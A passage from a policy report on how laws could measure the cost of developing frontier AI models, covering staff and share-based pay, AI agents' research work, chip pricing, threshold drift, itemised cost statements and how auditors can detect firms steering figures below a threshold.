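The other errors in the table all come from shared staff. A law could treat dedicated teams as a direct cost and divide the cost of all other staff between models by a fixed key, such as each model's share of development chip-hours. That would be crude, but it would not rely on staff remembering how they split their time.

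### Staff costs for four well-known models

Outsiders have little choice but to use headcount. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, starting from the contributors each developer had listed:

Staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × yearly pay × years of development

They included researchers, engineers and managers, but left out operations and data-centre staff. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on the project, with a median of 20%. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, equivalent to about 57 full-time people at the median, with a range of 14 to 227.

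One estimate of staff pay combined data from two public salary websites, one of which supplied figures for Google software engineers. It put base salaries at $140,000 to $160,000 and yearly share awards at $35,000 to $490,000. With taxes and benefits, the median total was $330,000 per person per year. At that rate, 57 people cost about $19 million per year of development.

The researchers then added these costs to the amortised cost of hardware and energy for all development. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total with share awards, and 19% to 33% without them. The proportion changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and hardware costs from $4 million to $90 million. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warned against applying the percentages to future models.

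Gemini Ultra had the highest proportion, 49%, which the researchers thought was unusual. Google's own chips kept the hardware cost low, and the model's report named 941 contributors. The researchers assigned different workloads to different roles and assumed that the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" had each spent about 1% of their time on the model. They still suspected their staff estimate was too high.

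For the invented developer, the same calculation puts staff at 63% of the total with share awards and 46% without. The 63% figure is above the 2024 range mostly because of higher pay. If staff cost $330,000 each instead of $1 million, they would account for 36% of the total, well within that range. But $330,000 is now far too low for a leading developer, mainly because of share awards.

### Pricing shares in a private company

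OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, as Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports about 4,000 staff, which implies a total of roughly $6 billion. It also reports that share-based pay was 46.2% of revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. These figures cover all employees, and researchers may well receive more than the average.

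That $6 billion is large even compared with OpenAI's computing bill. Subtracting the payments to Microsoft that Zitron reported from OpenAI's 2025 research and development expense leaves $8.59 billion, which had to cover research staff, their share awards and any computing from other suppliers. The accounts Zitron described do not separate these items, so an outsider cannot tell how much of OpenAI's research spending went on people.

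Leaving share awards out of a cost test would make the test easy to avoid. If the invented developer paid each person $250,000 in cash and $750,000 in shares, instead of $500,000 of each, its cash pay would fall from $150 million to $75 million for the same work. However, the company pays no cash when it grants shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the company.

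Share awards are difficult to price while a company is private because its shares have no daily market price. The company has to rely on a valuer's estimate or on what investors paid in the last funding round. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17 before its planned stock-market listing, gave an estimated price of $70 to $78 per share and stated that the shares had never had a public market.

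The value of share awards can also change quickly. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including $72.4 billion in non-cash charges for changes in fair value, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares, because the shares had risen in value. Employees' awards are claims on the same shares, though these charges were not for pay.

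American accounting rules generally value a share award on the day the company grants it and spread that value over the years the employee has to work to earn it. If the invented developer's shares triple in value between the grant and the day its staff receive them, the awards cost $150 million at the grant price and $450 million at the later one. The grant price is the better choice for a threshold, because the developer knows it in advance and a rise in the share price does not make the model more capable. Oddly, though, an engineer who joined before the rise then costs less than a new colleague awarded the same number of shares.

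The timing of the expense also matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded $1.07 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026, but had yet to recognise another $32.3 billion of expense for restricted stock units (promises of shares to employees who meet certain conditions, usually staying for a set time). If Anthropic spread the $32.3 billion evenly over four years, it would record about $2 billion a quarter, almost twice the third-quarter amount.

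The recorded amount was about 6% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, which was $17 billion according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Part of the gap between that and OpenAI's 46.2% comes from Anthropic's higher revenue, and perhaps from when each company recognises its awards, rather than from OpenAI being more generous. Private companies often grant shares that employees receive only after a listing or sale, and may record no expense for them until then. A cost test that relied on the accounts could therefore assign several years of pay to whichever model the company was developing when it listed.

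Calcalist reported that OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses worth several million dollars each. Such a bonus might reward work on a finished model or persuade someone to stay for the next one. Unless the terms are clear, the developer can choose which model's development cost includes the bonus.

### How much research AI agents do

Developers now give much of this work to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reports that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026) gives the figure as over 90% of contributions in September 2026, and reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

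Neither number measures how much labour the agents replaced. Engineers still decide what to build and review the results, and a company can produce 45 times as much code without doing 45 times as much useful work. Allocating staff costs by lines of code would be a particularly bad method, since it would assign the largest share to whichever project generated the most code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure of how much AI research and development is done by AI. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either worked with people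 or led, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

To produce the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and messages for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The index estimates who leads the work. It doesn't follow that the company needed 26% fewer staff-years, or that agents accounted for 26% of its research costs.

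METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A regulator trying to price the agents' work would face the same uncertainty, even with full access.

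### Labour, computing or overhead

Suppose AI agents let the invented developer make the same model with 200 staff-years instead of 300. The agents use 10 million chip-hours that would otherwise have been idle. Those chip-hours cost $14 million at amortised prices. If customers would pay $8 for the answers that one chip-hour produces, the same work is worth $80 million.

| What the test counts | 300 staff-years, no agents | 200 staff-years, agents at amortised cost | 200 staff-years, agents at customer price |
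|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only, with agents classed as labour | $173 million | $173 million | $173 million |
| Computing only, with agents classed as computing | $173 million | $187 million | $253 million |
| Computing and cash pay | $323 million | $287 million | $353 million |
| Computing, cash pay and share awards | $473 million | $387 million | $453 million |

Agents could arguably be classed as labour, because they do work that engineers used to do. If a test excludes the cost of engineers but counts the cost of agents, a developer that saves money by replacing engineers with agents will appear to have spent more on the model. But classing agents as labour under such a test would remove a growing part of the developer's computing from the total. Once agents were running most jobs on the cluster, almost any job could qualify as labour.

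Classing agents as development computing is safer than classing them as labour. Casper and colleagues do not discuss agents, but the labour they exclude is human, and they count technical spending unless an exemption applies, such as the one for safety work. On that wording, the chip-hours that agents use to improve a model count. So do the experiments that agents start, since these use chips in the same way as experiments started by people.

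The European Commission's exemption for computing that helps only through lessons learnt by humans is harder to apply when AI agents interpret the results. An agent may read the result of an experiment and change the next model's design without any human learning anything. Read literally, the exemption would not cover that experiment, although it would cover the same experiment if a researcher had studied the result.

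The cost of some agents is general overhead. An agent that checks invoices should be counted under the accounts department, while the cost of one that maintains shared training software should be divided among models, as an engineer's salary would be. The developer can see from its request records who gave an agent a task, but not always which model the task was for. Staff time also becomes harder to divide, because one engineer can supervise agents working on three models in the same hour.

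Anthropic has shown that a developer can sort at least some of its computing by purpose. It measured how much went to AI development and how much to safety research during one week in July 2026. A cost test would need similar records for a whole project, with each model listed separately.

The cost of using AI agents for research includes the cost of supervising them, much as the cost of a team includes its manager's salary. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and send around 50 of the most serious to human reviewers, IT之家 reports. Counting this cost towards a threshold, however, would give a developer near the threshold a reason to monitor its agents less.

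### Charging agents at cost or at the customer price

One advantage of using the customer price is that a company without its own model has to pay it. If a startup bought the same agent work from the invented developer, it would pay $80 million, while the developer would report $14 million for using its own agents. Casper and colleagues point out that the cost of queries bought from an outside provider is easy to audit, even when the buyer doesn't know how much computing they used.

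For a developer's own agents, though, the customer price is a poor measure of cost. It includes profit that the developer would be paying to itself, and it may also include part of the cost of developing the model the agents run on. That earlier cost would then enter the new model's total without anyone having decided that it belonged there. The price can also change for commercial reasons while the agents' work stays the same. If the agents run on an unreleased model, there is no customer price.

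It makes more sense to price the agents' chip-hours the same way as the rest of the developer's computing. Under a market-rent test, the 10 million chip-hours would cost $30 million. The startup would still report $80 million for the same work, because it pays for the seller's model and profit as well as the chips.

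## Adding up the total and comparing it across developers and years

With staff included, the invented developer has a figure for every part of its model's cost. The table lists the main totals from the earlier steps.

| Costs counted | Price basis | Total ($ million) | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Added power and site costs only | 14 | No |
| Final run | Six-year life | 60 | No |
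| Final run | Five-year life | 69 | No |
| Final run | Three-year life | 106 | Yes |
| Final run | Market rent | 144 | Yes |
| All development computing | Five-year life, no idle time | 173 | Yes |
| All development computing | Five-year life, idle time shared | 191 | Yes |
| All development computing | Market rent | 360 | Yes |
| Development computing, staff and share awards | Five-year life, idle time shared | 491 | Yes |
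| Development computing, staff and share awards | Market rent | 660 | Yes |
| The whole cluster | Purchase price | 1,000 | Yes |

Even excluding the purchase of the cluster, the highest total is about 46 times the lowest. The three totals below $100 million all count only the final run. A law that counts only the final run must specify the price basis, because that determines whether the law covers this model. If the law counts all development computing, the model is well above the threshold at either market rent or five-year amortised cost.

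### Which choices move the total most

The next table ranks the choices by how many times larger the total becomes.

| Choice | Change ($ million) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the cluster's full purchase price instead of five-year amortised cost | 69 to 1,000 | 14 |
| Add the chips' depreciation to power and site costs | 14 to 69 | 4.8 |
| Add staff and share awards | 191 to 491 | 2.6 |
| Count all development computing instead of the final run | 69 to 173 | 2.5 |
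| Use market rent instead of five-year amortised cost | 69 to 144 | 2.1 |
| Use a three-year life instead of a six-year life | 60 to 106 | 1.8 |
| Share the cost of idle time | 173 to 191 | 1.1 |

The top two rows use extreme methods that few drafters would choose for a single model. Among the other rows, the largest effects come from what the law counts, followed by the price basis.

The ranking could differ for another developer. If staff were paid what Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024, including their pay would multiply the invented developer's total by 1.5, less than the choice of useful life does. Idle time would matter much more on a cluster idle for 40% of the year.

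The effects also compound. Counting all development computing and pricing it at market rent multiplies the $69 million by 5.2, to $360 million.

### Choices that a different threshold could correct

A choice about which costs to count doesn't distort comparisons between developers if it multiplies every developer's total by the same factor. If all development computing cost every developer 2.5 times as much as its final training run, a $100 million threshold for the final run would cover the same models as a $250 million threshold for all development computing. Legislators could then pick whichever was easier to measure and set the threshold to match.

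Adjusting the threshold does not help when the choice of which costs to count changes the order of developers. Cottier and colleagues gave a range of 1.2 to 4 for the ratio of total computing cost to final-run cost. Suppose one developer has a $90 million final run and a ratio of 1.2, and another has a $60 million final run and a ratio of 4. Their totals are $108 million and $240 million. A final-run threshold of $80 million covers only the first developer. No threshold for total computing cost can do the same, because any figure low enough to cover the first developer also covers the second.

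Many choices can have either effect, depending on how the law handles them.

| Choice | Shifts developers roughly alike if | Can change their order if |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Final runs are a similar share of everyone's computing | Some developers experiment much more than others |
| Useful life | The law sets one life for all | Each company uses its own estimate |
| Rent | The law sets one price for each type of chip | Each company uses its own contract or provider |
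| Idle time | Everyone's clusters are about equally busy | Some clusters are half empty |
| Staff | Pay and team sizes rise in line with computing | Pay differs by place, or one company replaces computing with research |

EconoTimes reported two measures of H100 rent in October, $2.74 and $3.53. If every developer used H100s, switching from the lower measure to the higher one would raise every total by the same 29%, and raising a $100 million threshold to $129 million would cancel the effect.

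If each developer used its own provider's list price, two models trained with the same number of chip-hours on the same chip could have different total costs. IntuitionLabs found in October 2026 that Lambda and Runpod listed the H100 at $3.99 an hour, while Amazon's cloud service charged $6.88 on demand. At those prices, 48 million chip-hours would cost $192 million or $330 million.

Differences between types of chip are harder to remove. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much rated performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. The estimate uses what Google paid its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers paid Nvidia for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. A test based on each owner's actual costs would therefore assign a lower cost to a model Google trained on its TPUs than to one that needed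 the same amount of computation on Nvidia chips.

### An owner and a renter with identical models

Suppose a rival trains an identical model with the same number of chip-hours as the invented developer, but rents its chips. The table compares the cost of the two final runs in millions of dollars. The last column applies the five-year discounts that Cape Fear Advisors found.

| Basis | Owner | Renter at $3.00 per chip-hour | Renter on a five-year contract |
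|---|---|---|---|
| Market rent of $3.00 for everyone | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Each company's own cost, with a five-year life for owned chips | 69 | 144 | 35–67 |
| Each company's own cost, with a three-year life for owned chips | 106 | 144 | 35–67 |
| Cash paid, in the year the owner buys its cluster | 1,014 | 144 | 35–67 |
| Cash paid, for an identical run a year later | 14 | 144 | 35–67 |

Only the first row treats the three companies alike. On a cash basis, the owner's cost goes from the highest of the three to the lowest from one year to the next.

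With a five-year asset life, a $100 million threshold covers the renter paying $3.00 per chip-hour and exempts the owner. Lowering the threshold to $60 million would cover both, but cost would still not reliably reflect the size of a run. If the renter also trains a smaller model with 32 million chip-hours, that model costs $96 million, while the owner's run costs $69 million despite being 50% larger. A threshold of $80 million would cover the renter's smaller model and exempt the owner's larger one.

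Separate thresholds for owners and renters would not work well either. Many large developers both own and rent, and a renter on a short contract can pay two to four times as much as one on a long contract.

The two Chinese companies in the study by Denain and Wu are a real example. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud providers, so its $141 million covers all of that computing. Z.ai owns and leases some of its equipment, but its $216 million includes only fees paid to outside computing services. The true gap is therefore probably wider than the published one, though perhaps not by much, since Z.ai appears to rely mainly on outside services for its core training. If Z.ai had relied mostly on its own chips, the same disclosure could have put its figure below MiniMax's even though it spent more.

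### Comparing developers in different places

A threshold in dollars also depends on exchange rates when a developer pays its bills in another currency. Z.ai reported its research computing in yuan, and Denain and Wu converted it at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the average for 2025. At that rate, a Chinese developer's spending of 700 million yuan on a model is $97 million, but at 6.8 yuan to the dollar it is $103 million. The exchange rate could therefore decide whether an American law with a $100 million threshold applies. A law could specify the average rate over the project or the rate on the day training starts. Pricing the computing at published American rents avoids the problem for that part of the cost, but salaries and data would still need converting.

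Power prices have a small effect on the total. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, and energy was only 2% to 6% of it. If the invented developer's electricity price doubled from 8 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the cost of its final run would rise by $4.4 million, or about 6%, from $69 million.

Subsidies can have a much larger effect. BLOOM, an open research model, had a grant of €3 million, and its developers valued its computing, including early experiments, at $2 million to $5 million in cloud prices. Those amounts are far below any threshold, but a government could support a much larger model in the same way. If it gave a developer 48 million chip-hours for free, the computing cost would be zero under a test of money paid and $144 million under a market-rent test. The market-rent figure is arguably better even as a measure of the developer's resources,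 because a government-backed developer is not short of them.

The same model can also have different legal costs in different American states. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with similar-looking compute thresholds could differ in the details of how they measure compute, so that one state covers a model and another does not. The risk is greater with cost because measuring it raises more questions. If one state counted the final run over a five-year life and another counted all development computing at market rent, the invented developer would report $69 million to the first and $360 million to the second.

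### How a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed dollar threshold covers different models each year as prices change. At $3.00 per chip-hour and the invented developer's speed, 10^26 operations cost about $104 million. The table shows how that cost changes if the rental price falls by 30% a year, or if it rises as much as one-year H100 contract prices did in the five months to March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

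| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Largest run that costs $100 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $104 million | 0.96×10^26 |
| $2.10, after one fall of 30% | $73 million | 1.4×10^26 |
| $1.47, after two falls of 30% | $51 million | 1.96×10^26 |
| $4.15, after a rise of 38% | $144 million | 0.69×10^26 |

After two falls, a developer could train a model with almost 2×10^26 operations and stay below the threshold.

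A yearly fall of 30% is close to the recent trend in purchase prices. Epoch AI divided the rated performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 45% a year, so the price of a given amount of performance fell by about 31% a year. Adjusted for inflation, the growth rate was 49%. General inflation therefore explains very little of the drift, so a threshold that follows consumer prices, as SB 1047's would have, corrects only that small part.

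The fall was also uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A legal threshold adjusted by a fixed percentage each year would have moved too fast at first and too slowly afterwards.

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, and purchase prices may have stopped falling so quickly since then. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 server manufacturers raised AI server prices by considerably more than their own component costs rose.

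Developers also do not all benefit from cheaper chips at the same time. An H100 bought in late 2023 gave little more than a third of the rated performance per dollar of a GB300 bought in late 2025. If both chips are assigned the same useful life and their age is not adjusted for, a run on the older chips would have almost three times the hardware cost of an equally large run on the newer ones, so a developer could move below a threshold just by replacing its cluster.

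Chip rental prices have not followed purchase prices. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, so the price per operation on those chips had not fallen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices for 17 chips from 75 providers and groups the chips by age.

| Chips released | Median on-demand price, October 2024 | Median on-demand price, November 2026 |
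|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The medians partly reflect changes in which providers and chips had listings each month, and the newest group combines an expensive data-centre chip like the B300 with a gaming card. Even so, prices for the newest and oldest chips moved in opposite directions, so a single price index for "computing" would have been wrong for developers using either.

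An index of what customers pay for AI models would have been even worse. Phillips attributes the fall in those prices in 2026 partly to cheaper open models and partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which made a training run cheaper.

The most accurate correction would adjust the threshold each year by the change in the price of an operation. But a dollar threshold adjusted perfectly in this way would always correspond to the same number of operations, so it would have no advantage over a compute threshold.

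The set of models covered by a fixed compute threshold also changes over time, because more developers can afford to cross it each year. The first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's dataset was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extending the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These figures include only notable, publicly announced models, so the true numbers are probably higher.

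An additional cost test would exempt some of those 200 models. If the rent fell by 30% a year for three years from $3.00, 10^26 operations would cost about $36 million, and a $100 million test would exempt runs of up to 2.8×10^26. That would be a useful correction if models of that size were no longer dangerous by then; otherwise it would be a growing gap in coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasise the drawback of covering too many models, which would divert regulators with little technical staff from the systems that pose the greatest risks.

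### The 2024 forecast of a billion-dollar run

Developers' budgets have grown faster than computing has become cheaper, so the largest models have moved further above a fixed dollar threshold even though the same money now buys a larger training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion for that projection.

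The paper suggested that the cost of a training run might reach $1 billion sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to that amount on a single run that year.

Known costs have since grown more slowly than the forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that by July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices. Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is $400 million, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought the cost to about $740 million. A tenfold rise over that period means costs about doubled each year, which is at the bottom of the 2024 range.

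The forecast could still prove right, since it had until January 2027 and the database includes only models with enough public information for an estimate. The largest developers can afford such a run. Anthropic's computing bill, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at $433 million for all of 2023, was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion run would have taken about a tenth of that quarter's spending. But that spending also covered experiments and serving customers, so it is not evidence that such a run took place.

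A billion-dollar model probably exists already under a broader definition of development cost. In the 2024 study, totals based on cloud prices were about twice the amortised costs, so the $400 million run would come to about $800 million. Multiplying that by 2.2, the study's median ratio of total development computing to computing for the final run, gives almost $1.8 billion before staff costs.

In 2023, a $100 million threshold for the amortised cost of a final training run would have been 2.5 times the cost of GPT-4's run. By mid-2026, it would have been about a quarter of the cost of the most expensive known run. The threshold would have had to double every year to keep its original position relative to the largest models.

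## Documenting and checking the figure

The hypothetical developer could report anything from $14 million to $1 billion for the same model, so a regulator cannot judge the reported cost without knowing how the developer calculated it. The developer needs a file that records each choice behind that cost and the evidence for it.

Casper and colleagues' fifth principle is that developers should produce an itemised report that an auditor can check. For each activity, such as fine-tuning, the developer would describe the work and its purpose, explain any use of open resources, justify any estimate or safety exemption, and give the calculation and result. Some choices, such as the useful life of the chips, affect every activity, so it makes sense to state them at the start.

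Developers probably have most of the evidence already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that leading AI companies probably track their computing meticulously to control costs and plan ahead, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by purpose. Developers could make this easier by labelling each job with a model and an activity when it starts. Someone who adds the labels a year later has to rely on memory, and may be biased by knowing which labels give the lowest total.

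### An itemised statement

Suppose a law counts staff pay, share awards and the amortised cost of development computing, but exempts tests for dangerous capabilities. The hypothetical developer could set out its methods in one table.

| Choice | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One model, from the first experiment to release | Project plan and release date |
| Price source | Purchase price of $1 billion | Supplier invoices |
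| Useful life | Five years, straight-line, no resale value | The same policy in the company's accounts |
| Allocation key | Chip-hours used, with idle time shared | Job logs |
| Power and site | $0.30 per chip-hour used | Electricity bills and site accounts |
| Staff method | Timesheets, with shares at their grant price | Payroll and share records |

These choices give a rate of $1.59 per chip-hour. The second table applies it to the final run and to the other 72 million chip-hours, using the activities from earlier examples.

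| Item | Quantity | Cost ($ million) | Estimate or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 48 million chip-hours | 76 | None |
| Abandoned run | 12 million chip-hours | 19 | None |
| Training with human feedback | 15 million chip-hours | 24 | Counted in full, though partly for safety |
| Research on stable training | 20 million chip-hours | 32 | Charged in full, though two later models may use it |
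| Other experiments | 20 million chip-hours | 32 | Team leaders estimated the purpose of unlabelled jobs |
| Cash pay | 300 staff-years | 150 | Shared staff recorded their own time |
| Share awards | 300 staff-years | 150 | A valuer estimated the share price |
| Total | | 483 | |
| Excluded: tests for dangerous capabilities | 5 million chip-hours | 8 | The developer judged that the tests only reduced risk |

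The statement should also list the 35 million chip-hours used to serve customers and the 20.2 million idle ones. The hours then add up to the 175.2 million that the cluster could supply, and an auditor can check the other categories for development work.

A regulator can use the last column to see which items to question. Dividing the research on stable training equally among three models would take $21 million off the total, and exempting the training with human feedback would take off another $24 million. This model would still be far above a $100 million threshold, but the same changes would put a model with a total of $120 million below it.

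### Estimates, updates and the burden on developers

Casper and colleagues, in their fourth principle, allow reasonable estimates when a developer cannot practically get exact information, such as the amount of computing used to produce answers from another company's closed model. They compare these estimates to the "fair value" figures that accountants use for assets without a clear price. They suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods, error margins and templates.

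An error margin can decide the result near a threshold. The European Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Developers also have to document their assumptions. If a cost test with a $100 million threshold used the same margin, a developer that reported $80 million might have spent as much as $104 million. Only estimates under about $77 million would be clearly below the threshold, so a law could require more exact records from developers that report between $77 million and $100 million.

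A study by Erben and colleagues for the JRC, the Commission's research centre, would let developers leave small items out of detailed tracking if together they made up less than 20% of training compute. The study reasoned that compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, so small errors matter little. The same allowance would be too generous for a cost threshold. If the threshold were $100 million, for example, a developer that had spent $120 million could leave out $23 million and report $97 million.

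The seventh principle is to update thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months. The EU has been much slower. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's compute threshold dated from 2023 and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

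If updates were very frequent, the rules could change twice during the invented developer's year-long project. To protect developers from changes mid-project, a law could apply the version in force when a project begins. Similarly, a change to the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations.

Casper and colleagues concede that detailed reports could burden developers and expose sensitive information. A competitor that obtained the hypothetical developer's statement would learn that the developer had used a sixth of its development computing on stable training and had lost 12 million chip-hours to a failed run. The developer could file only the totals and let auditors read the logs at its offices. The U.S. House bill allows similar precautions in safety audits, including limits on copying and note-taking.

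The burden would be heaviest for developers close to the threshold. A company that has clearly spent $500 million has no reason to argue over a $5 million experiment, while one that reports spending $98 million must be able to defend almost every item.

### Ways to bring a figure under a threshold

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the letter of the law, work against its intent and make economic sense for the company.

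The table lists six ways to reduce a reported cost. Several of the examples come from earlier sections, and their price bases differ.

| Method | Example | Sign in the records | Possible ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign part of the training to an earlier project | $144 million to $54 million | The "new" run starts from trained weights | A prototype turned out well |
| Have an affiliate do part of the training | $144 million to $54 million | Weights arrive from the affiliate for little or no payment | The group already had a separate research company |
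| Lengthen the chips' useful life from three years to four | $106 million to $83 million | The company's accounts use a shorter life | The chips are lasting longer than expected |
| Get a low price from a related supplier | $144 million to $96 million | Unrelated customers pay more on similar terms | A discount for volume or a long commitment |
| Charge idle time to customer service | $113 million to $90 million | "Serving" chips receive few requests | Spare capacity for busy hours |
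| Release a part-built model openly, then finish it | $144 million to $54 million | Final training starts from the released weights soon afterwards | The company normally publishes its models |

Training logs are good evidence of whether a developer has attributed part of a model's training to an earlier project. A model that starts from random weights predicts no better than chance at first, and developers normally log its error rate throughout training. If the error is already low at the start of a supposedly new run, somebody has trained the weights before. Hiding that earlier training would be evasion under a law that counts the cost of inherited weights. Under a law that counts only the "final training run", it might be avoision, which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The project's first budget could help settle the matter. If managers approved 48 million chip-hours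 for one model and later renamed the first 30 million a prototype, they would need a good explanation for the change.

Moving work to an affiliate doesn't lower a developer's counted cost under a law that adds the group's costs together, as the FRONTIER Act does. Ball's draft federal statute defines affiliates to include companies in which another company owns or controls at least 25% of the voting interests. A developer could still keep the cost of work out of its total by giving the work to a company in which it held 24%, unless it controlled that company in some other way.

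A longer useful life for an asset probably reflects an ordinary business decision if the company also uses it in its accounts, where investors can question it. It is much more suspicious if it appears only in the cost statement.

A low price from a related supplier is harder to classify. An auditor can compare it with what unrelated customers paid for similar chips over a similar term, but may find few good comparisons for a very large contract.

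A developer can fairly record idle time on chips bought to serve customers as a cost of serving them. But if the chips were training the model during that time, the record is false and the developer has done more than avoid the threshold.

Releasing a model openly puts a company at a real commercial disadvantage, since competitors get the weights for free. Open release is ordinary business for a company that publishes all its models. It looks more like avoision, the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, when a company that normally keeps its models closed publishes a half-trained one and resumes training a week later. If the exemption for open resources excluded the developer's own recent releases, their cost would count for both companies, and no one would have to prove a motive.

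### What an auditor can confirm

An auditor can check payments against invoices, bank records and payroll. For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a cloud provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. The same comparison would reveal hours missing from a developer's statement. The paper adds that providers would probably need to share information, because a customer can spread its work across several of them. For chips the developer owns, the auditor would have to use chip counts and power records instead.

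The statement should also agree with the company's accounts. The hypothetical developer's cluster cost $246.5 million for the year, including power and site. If the developer assigns $191 million of that to development, its accounts should show the remaining $56 million or so as the cost of serving customers. A developer that gave investors a much higher figure for serving customers would have to explain the difference.

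Another check uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 46 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.4×10^26 operations, the same as the invented developer's final run. If the job logs contained only 30 million chip-hours, either the chips ran 60% faster than usual or the logs are missing some hours.

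This check works well for finding large omissions but not small ones. Erben and colleagues compared published estimates for many models and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. The methods should agree more closely when a developer uses its own records, since outsiders often have to guess the chips' speed or the amount of data.

An auditor can confirm from logs that an experiment used 2 million chip-hours, but must judge whether it was for this model, the next one or general research. A proposal written before the experiment is better evidence of its purpose than an explanation written afterwards. The auditor can also check whether the developer treated similar work the same way in earlier years, a consistency that the federal cost accounting standards require of contractors.

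To simplify the question, Ball's draft counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research. If "predominantly" means more than half, a shared laboratory might count in full when 55% of its work was frontier research and not at all when 45% was. This would avoid dividing the cost, but someone would still have to judge the purpose of the work, and a small change in that judgement could include or exclude the laboratory's entire cost.

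Few existing rules provide for any of these checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the compute rules it examined relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. The FRONTIER Act requires audits of large developers, but those audits examine whether a developer follows its safety framework. The Act's registration form covers owners and contact details but not spending. Like SB 1047's audits, neither requirement would apply to a developer whose own figures put its spending just below the threshold. A law could close this gap by requiring a cost statement from every developer whose model passes a compute threshold, whatever the model cost.

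### When the forecast is wrong

A duty that applies before training depends on a forecast. Erben and colleagues set out what a developer typically knows at each stage.

| Time before training | What the developer knows | Uncertainty about compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3–12 months | Most computing it could use, approximate model size | Very high |
| 1–3 months | Design, amount of data, preliminary plan | Substantial |
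| 2–6 weeks | Results of smaller experiments | Some |
| Up to 2 weeks | Final settings and committed chips | Low |

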